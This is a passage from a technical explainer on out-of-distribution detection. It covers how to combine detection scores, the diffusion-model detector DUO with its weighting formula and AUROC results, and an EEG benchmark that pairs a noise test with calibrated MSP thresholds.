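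| Both rise by 2 | 64% | 64% | 88% | 77% |
| A rises by 2, B falls by 2 | 64% | 0.01% | 5% | 52% |

Adding B helps the test detect the inputs in the second row, which A misses, but the test loses some power on those in the first. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the engineer thinks each kind of input is. If B detects none of the out-of-distribution inputs that occur, adding it only reduces the test's power.

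The dilution gets worse with more scores. If A rises by 2 and eleven other scores contribute nothing, the sum of all twelve has a power of 14%, compared with 29% for Bonferroni's method. An engineer who adds statistics just in case should therefore prefer a rule based on the smallest p-value to a sum.

A score that doesn't change on OOD inputs can still be useful if it is correlated with one that does. Suppose score A rises by 2 standard deviations on OOD inputs, score B stays the same, and their correlation is 0.8 on both ID and OOD inputs. Subtracting 0.8 times B from A removes most of A's variation but keeps its shift. The shift is then 3.3 standard deviations of the new score, and the AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.99. Likelihood ratios benefit from the same effect when the two models' likelihoods share most of their variation.

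### Two measurements from one diffusion model

Javid and colleagues combine two scores from the same diffusion model. The first is the reconstruction error. The detector adds noise to an image, uses the model to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. This score, like likelihood, tends to make simple images look in-distribution. With models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, they measured a lower reconstruction error on SVHN than on the ID images.

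For an ideal model, the average difference in denoising error between OOD and ID images provably has two parts. The first is the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, even when each has a model trained on it. The second measures how badly the ID model fits the OOD images, and is never negative. This split resembles the earlier one of the average log-likelihood into entropy and divergence. On SVHN, the first part was negative, and the second offset only 18% to 51% of it.

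The second score is the sensitivity of the network's intermediate features. The detector shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and measures how much the features change, counting only the three strongest patterns of change.

To see why this might help, suppose the ID data lie on two parallel flat sheets and the OOD data lie halfway between them. If heavy noise hides which sheet an input came from, the model predicts a point near the middle, so it restores OOD inputs better than ID inputs. But a small shift towards either sheet changes the prediction most when the input is near the middle, so the model's sensitivity is higher for OOD inputs on average. The proof concerns the output of an ideal model, and the evidence for using intermediate features is mainly experimental.

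The detector, called DUO, combines the scores in four steps:

1. Compare ordinary ID images with rotated and flipped copies, and choose the layer whose sensitivity separates them best.
2. Choose the noise levels at which sensitivity varies least, relative to its average, on ordinary ID images.
3. Standardise both scores on held-out ID images, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Add them with weights γ for reconstruction and 1 − γ for sensitivity, and flag high totals.

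The rotated and flipped images also determine γ. If they raise the two scores by Δ_R and Δ_J standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the scores on ID images, the best weight is

γ = (Δ_R − ρΔ_J) / [(1 − ρ)(Δ_R + Δ_J)]

provided that it lies between 0 and 1. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the shifts are 0.44 and 2.63 and the correlation is −0.10, which gives γ = 0.21, so sensitivity gets most of the weight. No real OOD images enter the calculation, but the rotated images still act as an alternative hypothesis. The weight is right for OOD inputs that affect the two scores in the same proportion as a rotation does.

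Over the twelve image pairs, DUO has an average AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore, the best of the other methods. DUO scores 0.986 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CelebA faces as OOD data, it scores only 0.544, while DiffPath scores 0.887. Each test uses only 500 ID and 500 OOD images, so an AUROC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.01. The difference between DUO (0.876) and EigenScore (0.880) on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is therefore too small to show which is better.

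### Separate thresholds for separate questions

The EEG benchmark also combines two scores by using them in separate tests rather than adding them. The noise test rejects segments that look unlike the training data, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. The second test corrects MSP so that it estimates the probability that the classifier is right, and rejects segments where this estimate is below 60%. The classifier gives a diagnosis only if the segment passes both tests.

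The OOD inputs in this experiment are the same test segments at the wrong sampling rate, 200 Hz. Each segment has one altered copy, so we can use the published totals to calculate the share of OOD segments that were accepted.

| Segments rejected by | ID accepted | OOD accepted | Accuracy, ID only | Accuracy, ID and OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither test | 100% | 100% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Noise test | 98.5% | 0.5% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
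| MSP | 88.1% | 90.3% | 83.8% | 69.3% |
| Either test | 86.9% | 0.5% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

MSP accepts more of the altered segments than of the ordinary ones, although the classifier is right on only about 54% of the altered segments. MSP is still useful on ordinary segments, where it raises accuracy by three percentage points, while the noise test hardly changes accuracy. The two tests reject largely different ID segments, so the combined system rejects nearly as many ID segments as the two tests' separate totals added together.

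The two tests complement each other here because one detects unfamiliar recordings and the other detects difficult ones. But this result depends on a fault that the noise test detects almost perfectly. When a filter weakens only the frequencies below 2 Hz, the noise test has an AUROC of 0.604 and would probably accept most of the altered segments at a 1% false alarm rate.
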